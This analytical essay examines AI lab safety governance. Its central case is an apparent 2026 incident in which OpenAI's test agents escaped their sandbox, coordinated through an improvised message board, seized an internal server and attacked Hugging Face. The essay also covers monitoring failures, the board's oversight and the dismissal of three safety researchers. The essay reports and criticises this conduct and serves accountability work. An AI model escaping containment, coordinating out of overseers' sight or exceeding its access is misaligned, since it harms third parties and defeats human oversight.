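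Trial records show how closely Microsoft followed events. An index of the exhibits on Hugging Face lists five pages of text messages from 17 to 21 November between Nadella and Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive. In another exchange, Nadella and two senior colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, discussed with Altman who should join the new OpenAI board that would oversee him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire.

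On a more sympathetic reading, Microsoft's offer may have seemed the responsible thing to do because it kept OpenAI's team together, even if at another company. Murati thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* reports that she feared its researchers would leave for rivals such as Google's DeepMind and Musk's xAI. Microsoft also had customers who depended on OpenAI's models. Scattering the researchers across several competitors would not obviously have been safer.

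Even so, the episode shows that a commercial partner is likely to use its leverage to protect its investment. OpenAI's directors had complained about missing approvals from the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, including one for Microsoft's own test. When the directors removed the chief executive, Microsoft used its influence to restore him. Nothing public suggests that it asked about those approvals first. A delay or a leadership crisis at OpenAI directly threatened Microsoft's large investment.

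An ordinary approval right can also let a partner block a safety measure. During the 2019 talks on Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, Dario Amodei, then a research leader there, made it his main safety demand that the company honour a "merge and assist" clause. Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing with another developer that was closer to building AGI safely, and help it instead. As the deal closed, Amodei discovered that Microsoft had gained a veto over any such merger, Tech Brew reports, citing The New Yorker's account of his notes.

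Fortune (2023) wrote in January of that year that Microsoft's new investment would effectively give it control of OpenAI until OpenAI had earned enough to repay the money. Microsoft did not have formal control, since OpenAI's directors were free to dismiss Altman ten months later, but the article was a fairly good guide to what would happen next.

Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis and gave it up in July 2024, when competition regulators were examining the partnership. By then, OpenAI's directors had created the Safety and Security Committee. Lopatto noted that Microsoft's lawyers questioned witnesses at the trial only to confirm that Microsoft had not been in the room.

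### The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, was in a much weaker position when it sought a shared safety body. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology. Google agreed, and reportedly also promised not to use the technology for military purposes.

The ethics board was meant to limit what Google could do with DeepMind after buying it. Once DeepMind's founders had signed the sale, they could no longer refuse the deal and could only ask Google to keep its word. The DSB, by contrast, joined two separate companies that each had something the other needed.

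Google never published the board's membership. The New York Times later reported that the board met in August 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and that Musk attended. Four months later, he helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. Google had a legitimate reason to be wary of inviting powerful outsiders to oversee a laboratory, since they could learn its plans and then start a competitor. In 2017, The Guardian was still asking what had become of the board.

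DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A body of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. The founders had little bargaining power because DeepMind depended on Google's money, and a Google company had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in 2019. Google also had a reasonable argument, since few owners would keep paying for a laboratory whose results they might not be allowed to use.

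In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. In 2025 it revised its public AI principles to remove a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Weapons had been among the founders' main concerns when they sold DeepMind, but Google made this change without the ethics board they had wanted to judge such decisions. A working board might still have agreed to it.

### Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic

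No public document gives Amazon or Google a safety role at Anthropic like the one Microsoft had on the DSB. By the end of 2024, Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion for a minority stake. When it announced the first part of that investment in 2023, Anthropic said its governance would not change and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would continue to guide the company.

Documents from a court case about Google's search business, which The New York Times obtained in 2025, showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could own no more than 15 percent. Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. A few months earlier, Britain's competition authority had concluded that the partnership did not give Google material influence over Anthropic's policies.

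Private contracts could still give an investor some influence. The US Federal Trade Commission studied Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. It reported in January 2025 that some of the cloud companies had rights to be consulted or to control certain decisions. The public version of the report does not link most of these rights to particular companies, and nothing in it suggests that partners jointly reviewed models before release.

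Both investors have practical leverage because they supply Anthropic with computing power and sell access to its models through their cloud services. Either could decline to offer a model it considered unsafe, though Anthropic could still sell the model directly. A threat to withhold computing power would be far more serious, but it would also damage the investor's own stake, and neither company is known to have made such a threat over safety.

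It makes sense to keep these investors out of Anthropic's safety decisions, because a partner that knows enough to review a frontier model is increasingly likely to compete with its developer. Google trains its own frontier models, and a seat on a review board would let it see what Anthropic was about to release and where that model was weak. It could also ask for a delay that suited its own launch. Microsoft poses the same problem at OpenAI now that it develops its own advanced models. Microsoft also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

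Anthropic therefore has no outside company that could refuse consent to a release. It is unclear whether Anthropic has lost much, because the DSB's approval meant so little in India.

### A panel to decide whether AGI has arrived

The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI created another joint arrangement, an independent panel of experts that must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has built AGI. The panel is not a safety board. The announcement did not name the experts or explain how the companies would choose them.

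The panel's purpose was commercial. Under earlier terms, OpenAI's board could decide by itself that the company had reached AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to the most advanced technology. Microsoft disliked this arrangement. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

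Microsoft's rights to models and products run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define those guardrails or give the panel any part in judging them. Schizer, the governance expert, told the court that the 2025 restructuring had expanded Microsoft's claim to revenue after AGI and that the nonprofit had not properly valued what it received in return.

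The panel would answer a factual question about capability, whereas the DSB was supposed to ask whether a model was safe enough to deploy. A model that fell well short of AGI could still be very dangerous, for example because it was good at hacking, and the panel would have no reason to look at it. A finding that AGI had arrived also could not stop OpenAI from releasing it.

The panel could still affect safety indirectly, because a public finding that AGI existed would put governments under pressure to respond. Independent experts are also better placed than either company to judge whether AGI exists, since verification would change how much money each company made. But the panel's job is to settle a question in a contract, and the companies can remove that question whenever they renegotiate. They revised their terms again in April 2026, six months after announcing the panel.

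## What did the layers do in OpenAI's 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but work continued each time, apart from a pause of about two days in July. There is no public evidence that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or either of OpenAI's boards heard about these signs before the attack.

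The attack began during a stage of development that these bodies barely oversee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads a report on a model's capabilities after evaluators have tested it, but these agents escaped during testing. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had no launch to delay.

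Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, one way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The prototype's conduct looks close to this description, but OpenAI did not rate the prototype in its summary of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Rating it beforehand would have been difficult, because the test was meant to find out what the model could do. As a result, the most dangerous test of a new model may take place before the SAG has decided how dangerous the model is.

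### What employees saw, and what they decided

Most of what outsiders know about the decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a second account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

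The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators' work provides good evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI's governance. The company limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May, and the investigators mostly studied the final week. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack were also out of scope. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI to learn who knew what and when.

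The table is based on OpenAI's published accounts, and "Not known" marks points they leave open. Artifactory is a service OpenAI ran internally to let agents download software packages without direct internet access.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign or event | Who saw it | Decision | Did the SAG, the SSC or the board know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to reach the internet through Artifactory and leave notes there for one another | Not known | Not known | Not known |
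| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An unnamed internal team | Not known | Not known |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call response staff | Advised that stopping the test was not required | Not known |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | Incident responders | Took it offline, closed known flaws and rebuilt it | Not known |
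| 7 July | Cyber tests restart | Not known | Restarted the tests; who approved this is not known | Not known |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and attack Hugging Face | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI staff | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Not known |
| 19–20 July | An alert about internal credentials leads to evidence of OpenAI's role | Security staff | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face | Executives received regular reports; when the SSC first heard is not known; SAG and full board not known |
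| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public | Tightened controls on research systems | SSC received briefings; SAG and full board not known |
| 28 July | OpenAI's review continues | Staff and outside advisers | Promised to take the completed review to the SSC and the SAG | SSC already informed; what the SAG knew by then is not known; full board not known |
| 6–7 August | Tests suggest that a new model, Astra, may be Critical in cybersecurity | Evaluators and unnamed experts | Paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls | Not known |
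| 18 August | OpenAI announces a wider slowdown | The public | Had paused some training for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold | Not known |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public | Announced new monitoring and response rules | OpenAI cites review through its safety governance processes and describes the SAG and SSC; dates and conclusions not known; full board not known |

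If the regular reports to executives reached Sam Altman, who sits on both boards, at least one director knew by about 20 July. But telling one director does not inform the rest of the board, as the directors learned after Microsoft's test in India.

### The advice of 27 June

The on-call staff who responded to the June alert traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

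This was harder to get right at the time than it looks now. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, and staff who stopped the test at every alarm would get few results. They also lacked an important tool, because OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct but did not run them on these tests.

The message board should still have worried the responders more than the scanning. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, so the message board showed that the test environment had failed, whether or not any single agent did anything alarming. Agents had also taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before. The responders apparently did not discover this until July, so the agents kept control for more than a week.

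OpenAI wrote that the staff "advised" against stopping, which suggests that somebody else could have decided otherwise. OpenAI has not named that person or said whether the advice went to anyone outside the response team. Someone senior in research or safety should probably have heard that isolated agents had begun to communicate, though a board committee can't reasonably be expected to review every security alert.

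The unnamed team that saw the agents in late May may have had an even better opportunity to stop them. OpenAI was still training the prototype then, and later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased over one of the training runs. Some successful attempts earned the model a reward, which could teach it to repeat them. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first board was available. Stopping the agents in May could therefore have changed what the model learned, while stopping them in late June could only have ended a test. Neither account explains what the team did about what it saw.

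### The restart on 7 July

Artifactory failed late on 4 July because the agents were using it heavily. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that could run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

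The repair was quick and seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed on 6 July. But agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and later that day they had a new message board. They went on to exploit a different, previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI's managers had treated the problem as a software fault. A security team can repair such a fault and reasonably declare the service ready for use. Somebody also needed to ask whether to keep testing models that had just taken over an internal server, and what those models might try next. Those are questions about the models' alignment, which closing one security hole does not answer.

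According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. A simple lack of evidence is therefore a poor explanation for the restart, since people at the company already had the relevant knowledge, including some who did the same kind of work.

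It is also unclear who had the authority to approve the restart. The SSC has the right to approve safety-related actions, but whether this covers restarting a test depends on its unpublished contract. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it and which teams must take part. This suggests that not everyone knew the answers in July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is close to an admission of fault, but in the technical report it wrote only that they "could have". The evidence supports "should" for the restart, since responders had by then found a takeover of an internal service. "Should" is more debatable for the June alert.

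### The week before OpenAI recognised its own agents

The agents' attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about the attack.

On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual use of credentials connected to Artifactory. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that OpenAI's server name appeared in its records. OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended, and agents had continued to break into its internal systems in the meantime.

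OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack, and for its review it had improved the monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour. The monitors might do less well against a model that behaved differently.

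The new response rule may matter more than the estimate. When the most severe alert goes off, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes stopping the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Neither change requires a decision from the SAG or the SSC, which is sensible because a committee can't meet within 30 minutes.

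### What the board committee did after the attack

The SSC knew about the incident by the time the public did. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and on their impact. The committee could have used this information to demand more.

OpenAI later described the committee's role in different ways. On 28 July the company promised to discuss its review with the SSC and the SAG after completing it. In a version of the same post from before the technical report came out, OpenAI (2026) said that the review was taking place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The version with the August update doesn't include that sentence. OpenAI may have removed it only because it introduced a promise to publish the technical report, which the company had done by then.

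The difference matters because a committee that oversees an investigation can decide which questions to ask, while one that receives a finished review has to work with the questions management chose. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote only that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and then described the SAG and SSC in general terms. It gave no dates and didn't report any objections or requests for changes from either body.

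Not For Private Gain wrote in September that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes. The group asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the committee of each incident and what the committee did in response. It also rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions.

That rating seems premature. The restart was probably a mistake, but there is no public evidence that directors made the decision, let alone that they made it to benefit stockholders. Staff may have wanted the results quickly because the tests were part of OpenAI's safety work. If the directors never heard about the problem, the failure was in the flow of information, and a rule about their motives could not have helped.

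OpenAI's head of safety systems had also announced his departure days before the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. No source connects his departure to the decisions in June and July, but it may have made it harder for staff to know whom to warn.

### Who ordered the August pause?

OpenAI responded much more forcefully after 20 July. It first paused the use of frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results, and the prototype had learned some of its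 bad habits during this stage.

The pause did not cover every kind of training, and some research resumed as staff moved it to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant amount of work on Astra and cyber models was still on hold. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research first priority to resume. It estimated that the new monitoring would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models.

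OpenAI announced all of this as "we" and credited neither the SAG nor the SSC. Management probably made the decisions, since they involved reassigning staff and delaying research across the company. The SSC was receiving briefings at the time and may have asked for the pause, approved it or only been told about it. The two delays its chair described in May came before the July attack, so they were not a response to it.

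OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, two days after it published the technical report. When it announced the pause, it had listed some conditions for restarting, including smaller-scale tests of the models' behaviour and more evidence of alignment. Outsiders do not know who decided that OpenAI had met these conditions. That decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as the pause, because the July restart had shown that a repair can look complete when it is not.

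### Astra reaches the Critical level

Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, a different research model from the same family had taken administrator control of Artifactory again on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stressed that the two models were trained differently in the later stages, which strongly affects how a model behaves.

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing its own tests and "expert assessments". It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's use with tools. This was a better response than in June, because OpenAI acted without waiting for proof.

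The SAG rules on such thresholds, so it should have been central to that conclusion, but OpenAI's August announcement did not mention it. The group may have made the finding in the usual way, with OpenAI announcing the result as its own. But readers cannot tell whether the experts OpenAI cited were SAG members, other employees or outsiders.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI's response as a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI could argue that Astra was not yet officially Critical in August, and that the controls it announced on 7 August were the missing safeguards anyway.

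That argument is partly reasonable, but it lets the company write the standard and decide that it has met it at nearly the same time. If the company had fixed a list beforehand, the SSC could have objected to an exception.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later, in its *Safety overview* (2026), it announced the release of what it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. It said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber use. The evidence had been building for weeks, so the release was less hasty than it looks from those dates, but outsiders had only two days to examine the designation before the model was in use.

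At the end of September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to act on its own than a model that answers one request at a time. Approval at launch therefore cannot settle every later question about how customers may use a model.

OpenAI has not published any SAG recommendation or SSC instruction for these decisions, or for its choice in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its managers may well have acted responsibly without pressure from the SAG or SSC, but the public decisions do not show whether either body would have stopped them if they had acted irresponsibly.

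### Anthropic found incidents of its own

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during cyber tests. Meta's models were involved in a similar incident.

According to Not For Private Gain, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta came from environments that an outside supplier had misconfigured, which gave the models access they should not have had. OpenAI's agents instead defeated controls that were in place, coordinated with one another on a large scale and learned some of the behaviour in training. The group reasonably considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

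OpenAI was the only one of the three companies whose employees noticed the trouble early. Its detection was better in that respect, but this also makes its failure to act more embarrassing. Anthropic made its discovery after a competitor had disclosed a failure of its own, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to look.

Anthropic's 2025 rule on reporting serious policy violations to the board might not cover a wrongly configured test, especially if a supplier made the mistake. A rule requiring reports of every unauthorised breach, whatever its cause, would leave less doubt about what to report. This would also apply at OpenAI, where responders first saw the message board as a security matter and only later as evidence about the models.

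### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, based the November lawsuit on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks financial penalties and court orders requiring the company to change its conduct. The complaint gives only the state's side of the case, and the state makes its factual allegations "on information and belief".

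Bonta's central allegation about governance is that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He alleges that the company broke its own policies, tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that its test environments were secure and its monitoring was robust.

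In August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI gave its account of the July events. It attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected" combination of circumstances, including impossible test questions and very persistent models. It said it had tested the environment beforehand and that the agents had escaped through previously unknown flaws. It also accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response had contributed.

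California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". After 5 July, another escape attempt was foreseeable, because agents had already reached the internet and taken over an internal service, though nobody could have predicted the exact flaws or the choice of Hugging Face as a target. The state's case therefore looks stronger on the decision to resume testing than on the original design of the environment.

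Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but this needs some qualification. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that its staff then contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face's public disclosure and records helped OpenAI establish the link. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered its agents' attack well after Hugging Face did.

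The state sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, and the complaint calls them together "OpenAI". The Foundation is a natural defendant because it appoints the company's directors and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety. A court order binding both would cover the people with formal power over the company as well as the managers who run the tests.

Treating the company and the Foundation as one avoids an argument over which was responsible, but it does not establish what each of them knew. The staff who advised against stopping the test worked for the company. If the Foundation's directors heard nothing until July, they may have failed to make sure such news would reach them. That failure would call for a different remedy than ignoring a warning would.

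Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July, the company had told the public about the Hugging Face attack and "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, and said it had found nothing else as severe.

These statements could both be true. OpenAI has since searched millions of records of its models' behaviour, so it would have found more cases, and many of the 80 may have been minor. The count also depends on how the company and the state define losing control. An agent that reads one forbidden web page and an agent that takes over a server could each count as one incident.

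Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. If he is right, even the state could not compare the full list of incidents with what OpenAI had disclosed, or check which had reached the SSC.

The California attorney general's office should have been unusually well placed to investigate the incidents. Unlike the public, it has a right under the restructuring agreements to meet OpenAI's leaders regularly and to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. California nevertheless says that it had to subpoena information and still did not get enough to understand what had gone wrong.

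## Does news of a risk reach the overseers?

News of a risk usually reaches OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) through the managers whose decisions the committee oversees. Under an agreement announced in November 2026, at least one outside assessor will also send the committee its unredacted findings. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, two of whom said the company had criticised their contact with outside safety organisations.

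A part-time director cannot read millions of test records or sit in on a security response, so someone else has to choose what the director sees. At OpenAI, that is mostly management. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the SSC would receive briefings on major releases and regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring. An alert during a test, such as the one on 27 June 2026, does not obviously belong in any of these.

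Directors can be badly informed even if nobody hides anything. A manager who honestly accepted the on-call staff's advice in June that the test could continue would have seen no reason to tell the board. A channel that bypasses management is therefore useful even when managers are trustworthy, because they may have misjudged the risk. The channel also helps if a chief executive misreports a safety review, as Altman reportedly did with GPT-4's features.

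### Channels that bypass management

An advisory group could report directly to the directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) writes its own recommendations but sends them to leadership, as the company confirmed in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Restoring the 2023 rule that the SAG's chair share each case with the board and leadership at the same time would stop management from withholding cases. This would take very little effort, though SAG members who depend on the chief executive for reappointment might still soften what they write.

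*Internal audit* is a team of employees who check whether a company follows its own procedures. Its head normally reports to a board committee, which also approves the team's work plan, so the auditors control the content and share control of the timing with directors. They could sample security alerts and trace where each one went. This would suit a failure like the one in June, when different teams each knew part of what had happened. But audits tend to come months after the event, and auditors who don't understand the models may check only that the paperwork is complete.

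Confidential reporting could be the fastest channel because the employee decides what to report and when. It can fail if the person who opens the report wrongly decides that directors don't need to see it. OpenAI's board announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, at the end of the investigation into Altman's dismissal. That investigation had given employees no confidential way to share what they knew, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

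Despite the hotline, a group of current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024 about weak oversight and missing whistleblower protections. They did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change the companies' incentives, as quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. California has since passed a law that provides some of the missing protections. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, employees can report suspected violations through a company policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate, but the framework does not require anyone to tell the SSC the result.

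Outside assessors write their own conclusions but can judge only what the company lets them see. The company usually reads their report first, which also gives it some control over when others see it.

### Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), employees could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate their reports and document any correction. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

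This gave the officer, Jared Kaplan, control over most of what directors heard. He also helped make the decisions that employees were most likely to complain about. The policy therefore called for a separate route to "one or more members of the Board of Directors" for reports about the officer's own conduct. It did not specify which directors, and Dario and Daniela Amodei both sat on the board, so a report about one co-founder could in principle have gone to another. Naming an independent director would have been safer.

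There is little public evidence that anyone has used the channel. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to some provisional tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A company review found the lapses, and nothing indicates that an anonymous report prompted the review. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports the officer has received. A low number would be hard to interpret, since employees might have seen few breaches or might not have trusted the channel.

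### The dismissal of three safety employees

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Common Dreams, which relayed the report, a company spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

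Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The three researchers published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day with a note from its "research leaders". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled or how.

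Each of the three described a different problem. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

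Balesni said the company told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak and colleagues wrote in the joint letter that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

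In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to their inbox for recruiting. According to the letter, the IT department failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a press article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

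OpenAI and the letter mainly disagree over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter describes internal policies "being developed in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidentiality but nobody had worked out how it applied to outside investigators. The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel files private, and a company that lets outsiders into its systems needs employees to respect the limits it sets.

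The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. If Korbak received no written explanation, his former colleagues are unlikely to learn which conversations are safe to have. Wang said the three were not the first to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. In 2024 the company reportedly fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

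Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", though the three did not quite describe themselves that way. Korbak and Balesni said they had shared information as part of their normal work, with approval or in good faith. Their account makes the case more worrying for the embedded assessor programmes, which depend on employees sharing information in this way.

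### Did any of the three bodies reply?

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which have very different powers. An employee who knew which body would handle the complaint would probably have written only to that one. Because the letter has three addressees, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it.

None of the three appears to have replied publicly, although one may have done so in private. OpenAI's research leaders did reply publicly, defending the decision the letter had questioned. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang said leadership claimed to "strongly agree" with the letter. In its note, OpenAI endorsed the letter's recommendation on keeping models monitorable and promised contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

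The letter also warned that employees had become afraid to discuss safety, which affects what the SSC will hear. Even if the SSC argued that hiring and firing are management's business, its directors could ask to see the investigation file without taking a position on whether the three should return.

They may also know enough to check part of the story themselves. The letter states that Balesni did his work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, at least one safety employee could already speak to directors without a formal channel. The letter does not name the directors, and Altman is one, so this contact may have done little to bypass management.

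### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

An embedded assessor is an outsider with continuing access to a developer's internal models, data and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such assessors. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also admit them and give them "employee-like access".

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

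Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing a flaw early could help attackers, but the delay is harder to justify for a finding about a company's conduct.

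Anthropic was the first to announce its terms, saying on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover.

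Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An explicit instruction like this would have made Korbak's position at OpenAI much easier to judge.

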